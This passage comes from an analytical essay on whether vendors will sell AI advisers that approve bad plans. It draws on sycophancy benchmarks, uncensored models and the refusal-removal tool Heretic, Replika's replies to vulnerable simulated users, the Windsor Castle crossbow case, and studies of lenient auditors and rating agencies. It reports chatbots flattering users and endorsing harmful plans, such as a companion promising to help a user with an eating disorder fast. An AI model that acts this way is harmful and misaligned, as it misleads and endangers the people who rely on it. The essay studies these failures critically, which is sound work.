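| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70 | 28 | 90 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 32 | 61 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 42 | 74 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41 | 62 | 74 |
| MythoMax (an open-weight fine-tune) | 56 | 88 | 93 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91 | 95 | 99 |
| Mistral Small (2603) | 84 | 96 | 97 |

Adding "right?" lowered agreement most in Claude Opus 4.6, by 42 points, and raised it most in MythoMax, by 32. But MythoMax's rise shrank to 4 points when Parikh had the models answer with A or B instead of yes or no, so most of the rise seems to have come from a tendency to say yes.

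Newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google tend to agree less when a user adds "right?", while some of their oldest models agreed slightly more. In Parikh's test, adding "right?" lowered GPT-4.1's agreement by 16 points and raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 4. Rozado's informal test seems to show the opposite trend, with GPT-4.1 flattering users more often than GPT-3.5 did. Both findings could be right, because a newer model may praise its users more while agreeing with them less.

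The newer models' resistance is easy to get around. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether it was the better choice, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by an average of 24 points across all of them. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often than usual when the user asked "right?" and 48 points more often when the user had already settled. If the same pattern holds for questions about acquisitions, the founder will hear fewer objections if she announces her decision than if she asks for confirmation.

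Some models agreed with almost everything. When Parikh named both options in the question and ended it with "right?", Mistral Small said yes 92 per cent of the time. An adviser with a consistent preference could say yes at most half the time, because it can't prefer each name to the other. GPT-3.5 Turbo said yes to every neutral question of the form "Should I go with Luna?", whichever option Parikh put forward.

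Parikh chose decisions with no wrong answer, such as what to name a cat, so a model that approves all of them might still warn the founder about her interest bill. His test also doesn't count objections, because a one-word "no" can be a refusal to choose. A person who read 47 of the longer replies beginning with "no" judged 24 of them to be refusals or some version of "it depends". All 54 models that Conlon and Schwardmann checked on economic decisions gave at least some reasons against the option the user leaned toward.

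### What personality settings change

ChatGPT's users can replace its default style with one of six personalities: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical. OpenAI says the choice affects how ChatGPT communicates but not its abilities or safety rules. None of the six turns off disagreement. Candid is supposed to point out risks and gaps in a plan, and even Friendly is supposed to bring up trade-offs and likely outcomes.

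OpenAI's sample replies give the same verdict in different tones. When a user asks whether she is overthinking an unanswered message, the Professional style replies "yes", while the Friendly style replies "Probably" and adds that this isn't a moral failing. The default style is the most evasive in this example, opening with an assurance that it is normal to spiral a bit.

OpenAI later added separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm, each with settings for more, less and default, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. These controls come close to the "friendliness" slider that Goedecke imagined. In the Oxford experiment, training models to be warmer also made them endorse more of their users' mistakes. It is unclear whether turning up ChatGPT's warmth does the same, since OpenAI may produce the warmth in some other way.

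Custom instructions are the closest thing to a switch that turns off objections. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) explains that users can write down how they want ChatGPT to respond, and that these instructions apply to new conversations. The founder could write "back my decisions and leave out criticism" once and never look at it again. OpenAI's rules allow this instruction, though a short one may not remove every objection.

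### Models that promise not to refuse

Makers of "uncensored" open-weight models advertise compliance with requests, and they offer thousands of models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 originals that appeared on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, between January 2024 and early March 2026, as well as 8,164 repackaged copies compressed to run on ordinary computers. The counts are approximate because GPT-5 sorted the models and 10a Labs didn't check its accuracy against human judgements.

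After Heretic, Weidmann's tool for removing refusals, came out in late 2025, the number of original uncensored models published each month rose from about 89 to about 338. NPR reports that Heretic needs only two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes.

A buyer doesn't even need to do that. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. Of these applications, 37 per cent are general-purpose chatbots and 30 per cent run on Hartford's Dolphin models. Venice.ai, which sells access to many models, commissioned its own version of Dolphin from Hartford. Venice.ai charges 20 cents per million tokens (word fragments) sent to its uncensored model, so the founder could submit the text of several long books for less than a dollar.

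The makers' stated reasons for uncensored models have little to do with bad business plans. Hartford concedes that OpenAI's restrictions are pretty good for general use, but he wants uncensored models for fiction with evil characters, for curiosity, and as a neutral base from which other people can build models with their own values. Weidmann told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever.

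Hartford's method shows why an uncensored model may still object. He took the examples that had taught a model to answer questions, deleted the refusals and "biased answers", and trained a fresh copy on the rest. A reply that says a deal will fail and then drafts the offer letter contains no refusal, so it would normally stay in the training data. He might delete some objections as "biased", depending on what he counts as bias. One reader asked him how he could identify bias automatically, and whether he was just adding his own.

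The main studies of uncensored models look at refusals, so they don't settle the question. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) examined 8,608 models and, according to 10a Labs, found that uncensored ones complied with 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests.

Counts of refusals can mislead even for ordinary assistants. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) describes a user who wanted Gemini to validate his tax protest, which was to claim 90 per cent of his house as a home office. Gemini praised "the spirit of your protest" but declined to endorse the claim. An automatic check recorded this as a challenge to the user, while human raters gave the reply the highest possible score for sycophancy. The check also recorded a challenge when Gemini told a user that his invented colour, "Blellow", was "absolutely a breakthrough".

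Some informal evidence suggests that uncensored models cheer people on. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told NPR that some have a "bubbly persona" that calls building a bomb a great idea. He didn't say how often this happens, or how the same models respond to a foolish but legal plan.

Parikh's panel includes several open-weight fine-tunes, though he didn't select them for being uncensored. One of the largest, Hermes 4 405B, agreed with 78 per cent of the questions ending in "right?". GPT-3.5 Turbo and the unmodified Mistral Small agreed with more, so a model evidently doesn't have to be altered to agree this often.

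Parikh also tested models from four projects that publish the results of each stage of training. Adding "right?" swayed all of them at every stage, and the later stages made all four agree more with users who said they had settled on an option. A small firm that copies these public methods would therefore get a fairly agreeable model without trying, but not one that approves everything.

### Companions on the customer's side

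Companion platforms come closer to selling support as the product. The data firm Appfigures counted 337 companion apps that were earning money in mid-2025, 128 of them new that year (Appetizer Mobile, 2025). The 337 apps took in $82 million in the first half of the year. At that rate, the average app would take in about $490,000 a year, somewhat less than the $600,000 in sales that the hypothetical fine-tuner needed to break even. If a few popular apps take most of the money, most apps probably earn much less than the average.

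Companion apps have large audiences, but their exact size is uncertain. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) cites 20 million monthly users for Character.AI, whose bankruptcy papers gave about 12 million. For Replika, one of the oldest companion apps, it cites 30.7 million downloads but only about 542,000 monthly users.

Replika's best-known slogan sounds like a promise never to object. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, quotes it as "Always here to listen and talk. Always on your side". The slogan is still on a development copy of Replika's website, but the company now describes Replika as "the AI friend to do life with". Its chief executive, Klochko, says the aim is to help users "flourish in real life", partly by nudging them to contact people they know.

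Even the old slogan isn't strictly a promise of agreement. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) points out that a companion designed to always like its user can still correct a mistake or refuse a harmful request, much as a warm adviser can object.

Juneja and Lomidze created nine simulated users to test how Replika behaves. Eight had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, and the ninth belonged to the misogynistic "incel" subculture. Each used a paid Replika Pro account and chatted with its companion before raising risky subjects such as self-harm, heavy drinking and violent fantasies. GPT-5 sorted Replika's 1,674 replies into four kinds.

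| Kind of reply | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Supports or mirrors the user | 90.9% |
| Gives a neutral, factual answer | 4.4% |
| Redirects the user | 3.3% |
| Rejects what the user said or sets a boundary | 1.4% |

Nearly half of the users' messages were constructive or neutral, so much of Replika's support was harmless. Juneja and Lomidze judged 15.2 per cent of the replies harmful, but the share rose to 71.8 per cent among supportive replies to users who said they intended to do something dangerous. One user with an eating disorder felt guilty about a meal and planned to eat nothing the next day. Replika promised to help her stick to the plan "no matter what".

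Replika did sometimes object, but selectively. Of the 23 replies that rejected something or set a boundary, 18 went to the incel, who received only a ninth of all the replies. The two users with eating disorders got two such replies out of 372, and the users with depression got none, although Replika redirected them 12 times. It gave no harmful replies in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts. Its makers may have trained it to handle the most notorious dangers and left it to be supportive about everything else, which would include a bad business plan.

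The 1.4 per cent is a rough estimate, because GPT-5's sorting matched a human's in 84 per cent of a sample, and errors at that rate could easily double or halve such a small share. The tests probably also predate Replika 2.0, which the company launched in 2026. When Juneja and Lomidze repeated the experiment on Character.AI, it did worse, with harmful replies in 35.7 per cent of 1,586 exchanges.

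### The man at Windsor Castle

A British criminal case revealed that an AI companion had supported a user's real plan. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a rope ladder and a loaded crossbow. A royal protection officer found him about two hours later (BBC, 2023). He told the officer, "I am here to kill the Queen."

Chail had confided the plan to Sarai, an AI "girlfriend" he had created on Replika, and the chatbot encouraged him, according to BreakingNews.ie. Before sentencing him to nine years, the judge had to resolve conflicting psychiatric evidence about his mental state in the months before the crime (Hilliard, 2023, *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*).

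Few plans are worse than Chail's, and Sarai, a chatbot on the publicly sold app Replika, supported it. We can't conclude from the case that Sarai would have supported any plan, or that Chail would have stayed at home if it had objected. But the case does show that an adviser needs little ability to be dangerously agreeable. Chail talked to Sarai in 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared, when Replika couldn't have built a financing plan.

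Replika's later record on violence is mixed. When Juneja and Lomidze's simulated incel described violent fantasies, 31.2 per cent of Replika's replies were harmful. Replika might now offer some resistance to a man with Chail's plan, but not reliably.

### What a buyer can get

Replika and Character.AI both often support plainly bad plans, but no test has found a product that always does. Replika objected a few times, the test of Mistral Small included no bad plans, and researchers have mostly tested uncensored models for other things. A product that always supports bad plans very likely exists somewhere, given how cheaply a fine-tuner could make one.

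None of these studies ran the obvious test of describing the same acquisitions, some sound and some ruinous, to an uncensored model, a companion chatbot and an assistant instructed to agree, and counting each one's objections.

Almost all adults can already get an AI that strongly agrees with them. The founder can fill in ChatGPT's text box in a minute, download an uncensored model for free or subscribe to an AI companion. She would mainly struggle to tell which products still object.

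The claim is weakest on capability. In 10a Labs' census, 41 per cent of the models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which makes them small enough to run on a laptop but far less capable than a frontier model. Even the best open-weight models are some months behind the frontier, and the tests of companions do not measure how well they would handle an acquisition. For now, the founder's most capable option is a frontier assistant instructed to agree. It could draft an excellent offer letter, but it might still point out the interest bill despite that instruction.

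## What happened in older markets for judgement and certification

AI advisers have been on sale for only a few years, too short a time to show how competition will affect them. Garages, rating agencies and auditors have competed for far longer, and their customers also pay to be assessed and hope for a favourable result. If competition tends to produce lenient sellers, it should have produced some in those trades.

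### Emissions tests in New York

New York State requires drivers to have their cars' emissions tested. It licenses private garages to do the tests and fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. A garage can't attract drivers with a discount, but it can attract them by passing cars that ought to fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010.

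Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and garages with more rivals were more likely to lose customers whose cars they had failed. Those customers also took their repairs elsewhere. Servicing and repairs for one common model cost over $2,200 a year, and garages typically make a gross profit of about half of what they charge for such work.

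Each extra rival within a fifth of a mile raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points on average, after allowing for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Since 93 per cent of cars passed anyway, that is roughly one more pass for every hundred cars that should have failed. The effect varied widely around this average.

| Group | Change in pass rate for each extra rival (percentage points) |
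| --- | --- |
| Cars from 2000 or earlier | 0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | About 0 |
| Ordinary cars | 0.11 |
| Luxury cars | About 0 |
| Established garages | 0.07 |
| Garages in their first year | 0.29 |

The difference between older and newer cars is the best evidence that garages were cheating. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the car's computer, but this also resets the computer's self-checks, and a car fails if too many are incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on cars from 2000 or earlier and only one on later cars, so the trick worked better on older cars. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those run by police departments, did not become more lenient when there were more garages nearby.

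Luxury-car owners were less likely to switch garages, so garages had less reason to please them. New garages with no rivals nearby were stricter than established ones. On these figures, new garages became more lenient only when they had five or more rivals nearby.

Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no garage had been so close to a rival, which is only about 2 per cent of the failures garages recorded. They caution that they can't be sure competition caused the leniency, since garages don't open in random places.

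Garages seem to be lenient even without close rivals. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York, which Bennett and colleagues cite, estimated that 20 to 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed passed fraudulently. Garages with no close rival were about as likely as the others to be among the most lenient tenth (9.6 against 10.4 per cent, a difference that could be chance), but they were more likely to be among the strictest tenth (10.9 against 9.1 per cent). Competition seems to have reduced the share of strict garages more than it increased the share of lenient ones. If AI follows the same pattern, the number of vendors won't much affect whether the founder can find a supporter, but it might affect whether she can find a candid adviser.

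In a covert check in Salt Lake City in 2001, nearly 10 per cent of the garages openly tested one car in place of another. This gives a rough estimate of p, the chance that any one seller will oblige, which is missing for AI vendors. If each garage independently has a 10 per cent chance of doing this, a driver who can try ten has a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one that will.

All these garages needed a licence and could lose it. In 2010, New York inspected garages nearly 7,000 times, sometimes undercover, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. The threat of losing a licence may have limited the cheating but didn't end it.

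### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, on a scale from AAA down to D. Borrowers pay for the ratings, and investors read them for free. Investors used to pay, but the rating agencies switched to charging borrowers in the early 1970s, at about the time cheap photocopying let subscribers share ratings. A borrower wants a high rating because it can then borrow at a lower interest rate.

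Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated credit rating until Fitch expanded. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses this difference to compare how the two older agencies behaved under more and less competition between 1995 and 2006.

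The older agencies' ratings rose in industries where Fitch gained market share. When Fitch's share of the ratings in an industry rose by 14 percentage points, about one company in five got a rating one step higher than it otherwise would have. After controlling for each company's finances and for lasting differences between companies, the figure was about one in nine and only weakly statistically significant. The increase was larger for companies with heavy debts, which had the most to gain from a good rating.

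The ratings also became less informative. In one of Becker and Milbourn's calculations, when Fitch's share was low, companies that the agency rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated safe enough for cautious investors. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. The link between ratings and the interest rates investors demanded weakened by a third.

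Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch grew faster in booming industries, and the individual bonds it rated tended to have lower ratings from the other two agencies. Both findings are evidence against the explanation that Fitch simply grew in industries whose companies deserved higher ratings.

Borrowers could not have made the rating agencies more lenient by dropping a strict one, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated nearly all American corporate bonds whether or not the borrower paid. Becker and Milbourn think reputation is the likelier explanation. As in Klein and Leffler's theory, competition reduced the future profits that an agency would lose by being lenient. A frontier vendor could soften its adviser for the same reason, even if no customer had left.

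Moody's chief executive suggested in a 2007 memo that competition might penalise the quality of ratings, according to *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014). The essay also quotes the complaint that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends". Issuers want high ratings, and investors don't want downgrades, presumably because a downgrade lowers the value of bonds they already hold.

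Competition doesn't corrupt every market for judgement, though. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that more competition improved stock analysts' work. Investors who use an analyst's recommendations indirectly pay for them. An analyst's short-term predictions also soon prove right or wrong, whereas an agency may rate a bond 10 or 20 years before it falls due. Like those investors, the founder pays for the advice she uses, but her acquisition will take a year to go wrong.

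*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt ratings, found that a newer agency, DBRS, was relatively lenient as it tried to win business. It also found that greater regulatory pressure weakened the agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to gain market share.

### Companies that change auditors

An auditor tells shareholders whether they can trust a company's accounts. An unfavourable opinion can lower the share price and make it harder to raise money, so managers who expect one may dismiss the auditor and hire another, a practice called opinion shopping.

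Early American studies concluded that opinion shopping didn't work, because the new auditor's first opinion was generally no more favourable than the old auditor's last. Clive Lennox argued that this comparison is misleading. Suppose 100 troubled companies change auditors, and 60 had unfavourable opinions before the change and 60 have them after it. If their troubles were getting worse, and 75 would have received unfavourable opinions from their old auditors, then changing helped 15 of them avoid one.

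Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, used data on British companies that had kept their auditors as well as those that had switched. He predicted what opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite choice. The prospect of a better opinion elsewhere was a highly significant predictor of which companies switched.

American companies must publicly report a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one. British companies did not have to at the time. In *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, Lennox (2002) used his method to estimate that opinion shopping motivated 17 per cent of American auditor dismissals from 1996 to 1998. Disclosure may have discouraged some companies, but it evidently didn't stop the practice. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) also found that Spanish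 companies obtained better opinions by changing audit firms, though not by changing partners.

Boards of directors have audit committees, which help oversee the choice of auditor. Lennox found that these committees were more likely to disapprove of dismissing an auditor when opinion shopping seemed to be the motive. But independent members were also more likely to leave the committees that disapproved. Managers may have pushed them out, or they may have resigned to protect their reputations, but either way the company lost a board member who had objected as well as its auditor.

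Most large companies don't shop around for auditors. FM magazine's *UK regulator considering mandatory audit firm rotation* reports that Britain's Competition Commission found 31 per cent of the 100 largest listed companies had kept the same auditor for more than 20 years. This supports MacAskill and Davidson's view that people rarely switch over mild annoyance. The companies that did shop around were those whose auditors were likely to criticise them, much as the founder would look for another adviser only after hers had objected.

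### The auditor that skipped the audits

BF Borgers, an American audit firm, seems to have often sold clients audit certificates without doing the work. In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the firm and its owner with fraud. According to the SEC (2024), 369 clients used the firm's audits and reviews in more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023, and at least 75 per cent of those filings contained work that fell short of professional standards. The owner had staff copy the paperwork from earlier audits and change the dates, and the resulting records described planning meetings that never happened.

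BF Borgers and its owner settled without admitting or denying the findings. They agreed to pay $14 million, or less than $9,400 per filing, and accepted a permanent ban on appearing before the SEC as accountants.

The case doesn't show that the clients wanted a lenient auditor. The SEC also accused the firm of telling clients that its work would meet the standards, so it may have deceived many of them. Others may only have wanted a low price. But an auditor that doesn't do the audit is unlikely to find anything to object to, and hundreds of companies used one for two and a half years in a heavily supervised trade. Neither the need for a licence nor the risk to its reputation kept the firm out of the market.

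The law firm Debevoise's *SEC Charges Now-Suspended Audit Firm BF Borgers* (2024) predicted that investors' lawyers would also sue the client companies, possibly under legal theories that don't require proof that a company knew of the fraud. If such suits succeed, companies will have a reason to check how strict their auditor is, and investors could recover money even when the auditor can't pay.

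### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to stop leniency comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for a random subset of 473 plants, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

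Those plants no longer picked their auditors. The experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and repeated some of their pollution readings to check them. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it how much random assignment would have achieved without the extra checks.

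In Gujarat, who hired the auditors mattered more than how many auditors there were. Auditors already competed and had reputations, but the plants they audited chose and paid them, so an auditor known for strictness would have lost customers. Once the plants could no longer choose or pay their auditors, an auditor had nothing to gain from pleasing them.

### When the buyer is the one misled

A driver who buys a false pass on an emissions test knows it is false, and other people breathe the fumes. The founder, by contrast, may believe the adviser that approves her deal, and she will bear much of the loss herself.

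Because of this, demand for leniency should be weaker for advice. Almost every driver of a polluting car gains from a lenient garage, and almost every borrower gains from a generous rating. The founder gets some comfort from false approval but then has to find $11 million a year. Studies of certifiers therefore probably overstate how many principals would look for an adviser that never objects. They overstate it less for a chief executive who is spending shareholders' money.

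The same difference removes a restraint on sellers, because nobody sets a rule requiring a strict adviser for the founder's private conversations. People who rely on a certificate have a reason to insist on a strict certifier, and some have the power to do it. Until July 2005, for example, Lehman Brothers used the lower of Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings to decide whether a bond belonged in its index of safer bonds, so a borrower had to satisfy both agencies. Lehman then began to use the middle of three ratings, including Fitch's, so a borrower needed to satisfy only two of the three.

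*Statutory Audit Services for Large Companies Market Inquiry*, by British competition officials, draws a related distinction. It calls an audit an "experience" good for managers, who can judge it by using it, and a "credence" good for shareholders, who can't judge it even afterwards. The founder is in both positions. She can tell at once whether her adviser is pleasant and quick, but may never find out whether its judgement was sound, so a vendor can compete for her on the qualities she notices and neglect the rest.

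Executive pay consulting falls between advice and certification, because companies hire consultants to advise on what executives should earn and can then show shareholders that an outsider approved the figure. *Executive compensation, compensation consultants, and shopping for opinion* studied a sample of large British companies from the FTSE 350 index between 2002 and 2008. Companies that switched their main consultant gave executives bigger salary rises that year and shifted executives' pay from shares towards bonuses, which made it less risky. Hiring additional consultants had no such effect. This is weaker evidence than that from Gujarat, because a company might change consultants and raise pay for an unrelated reason, such as a new strategy. But it suggests that clients shop among advisers as well as certifiers, at least when somebody else pays for the result.

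The founder would be in a similar position if she showed her board a memo in which an AI approves the acquisition, because she would be using her adviser as a certifier. The directors could then use Gujarat's remedy and choose and pay for an adviser themselves. The plants in Gujarat had to accept the auditor they were given because the law required an audit, but a founder who owns her whole company doesn't have to accept an adviser chosen by someone else.

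### Selling without a licence

New York could take away a garage's licence, and the SEC could ban BF Borgers from the trade. Most companies that sell AI advice never needed a licence, so nobody can bar them in the same way. They also usually break no law by agreeing with a customer. An adviser that never objects is therefore easier to supply than a lenient certificate.

Licences also limit where a buyer can go. A pass from an unlicensed garage is invalid, so a driver who wants to cheat has to find a dishonest mechanic among the garages that the state inspects. But the founder can take encouragement from anyone, including a model running on her own laptop.

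The rules that restrict certifiers also guarantee them customers. A driver who expects to fail still has to take the test, and a company that fears criticism still has to have an audit, so both have a strong reason to look for a lenient examiner or auditor. By contrast, nobody has to ask an AI whether a plan is wise. A founder who doesn't want to hear objections can decide on an acquisition alone and ask the AI only for the offer letter. She would need an adviser that never objects only if her ordinary assistant raised objections she hadn't asked for.
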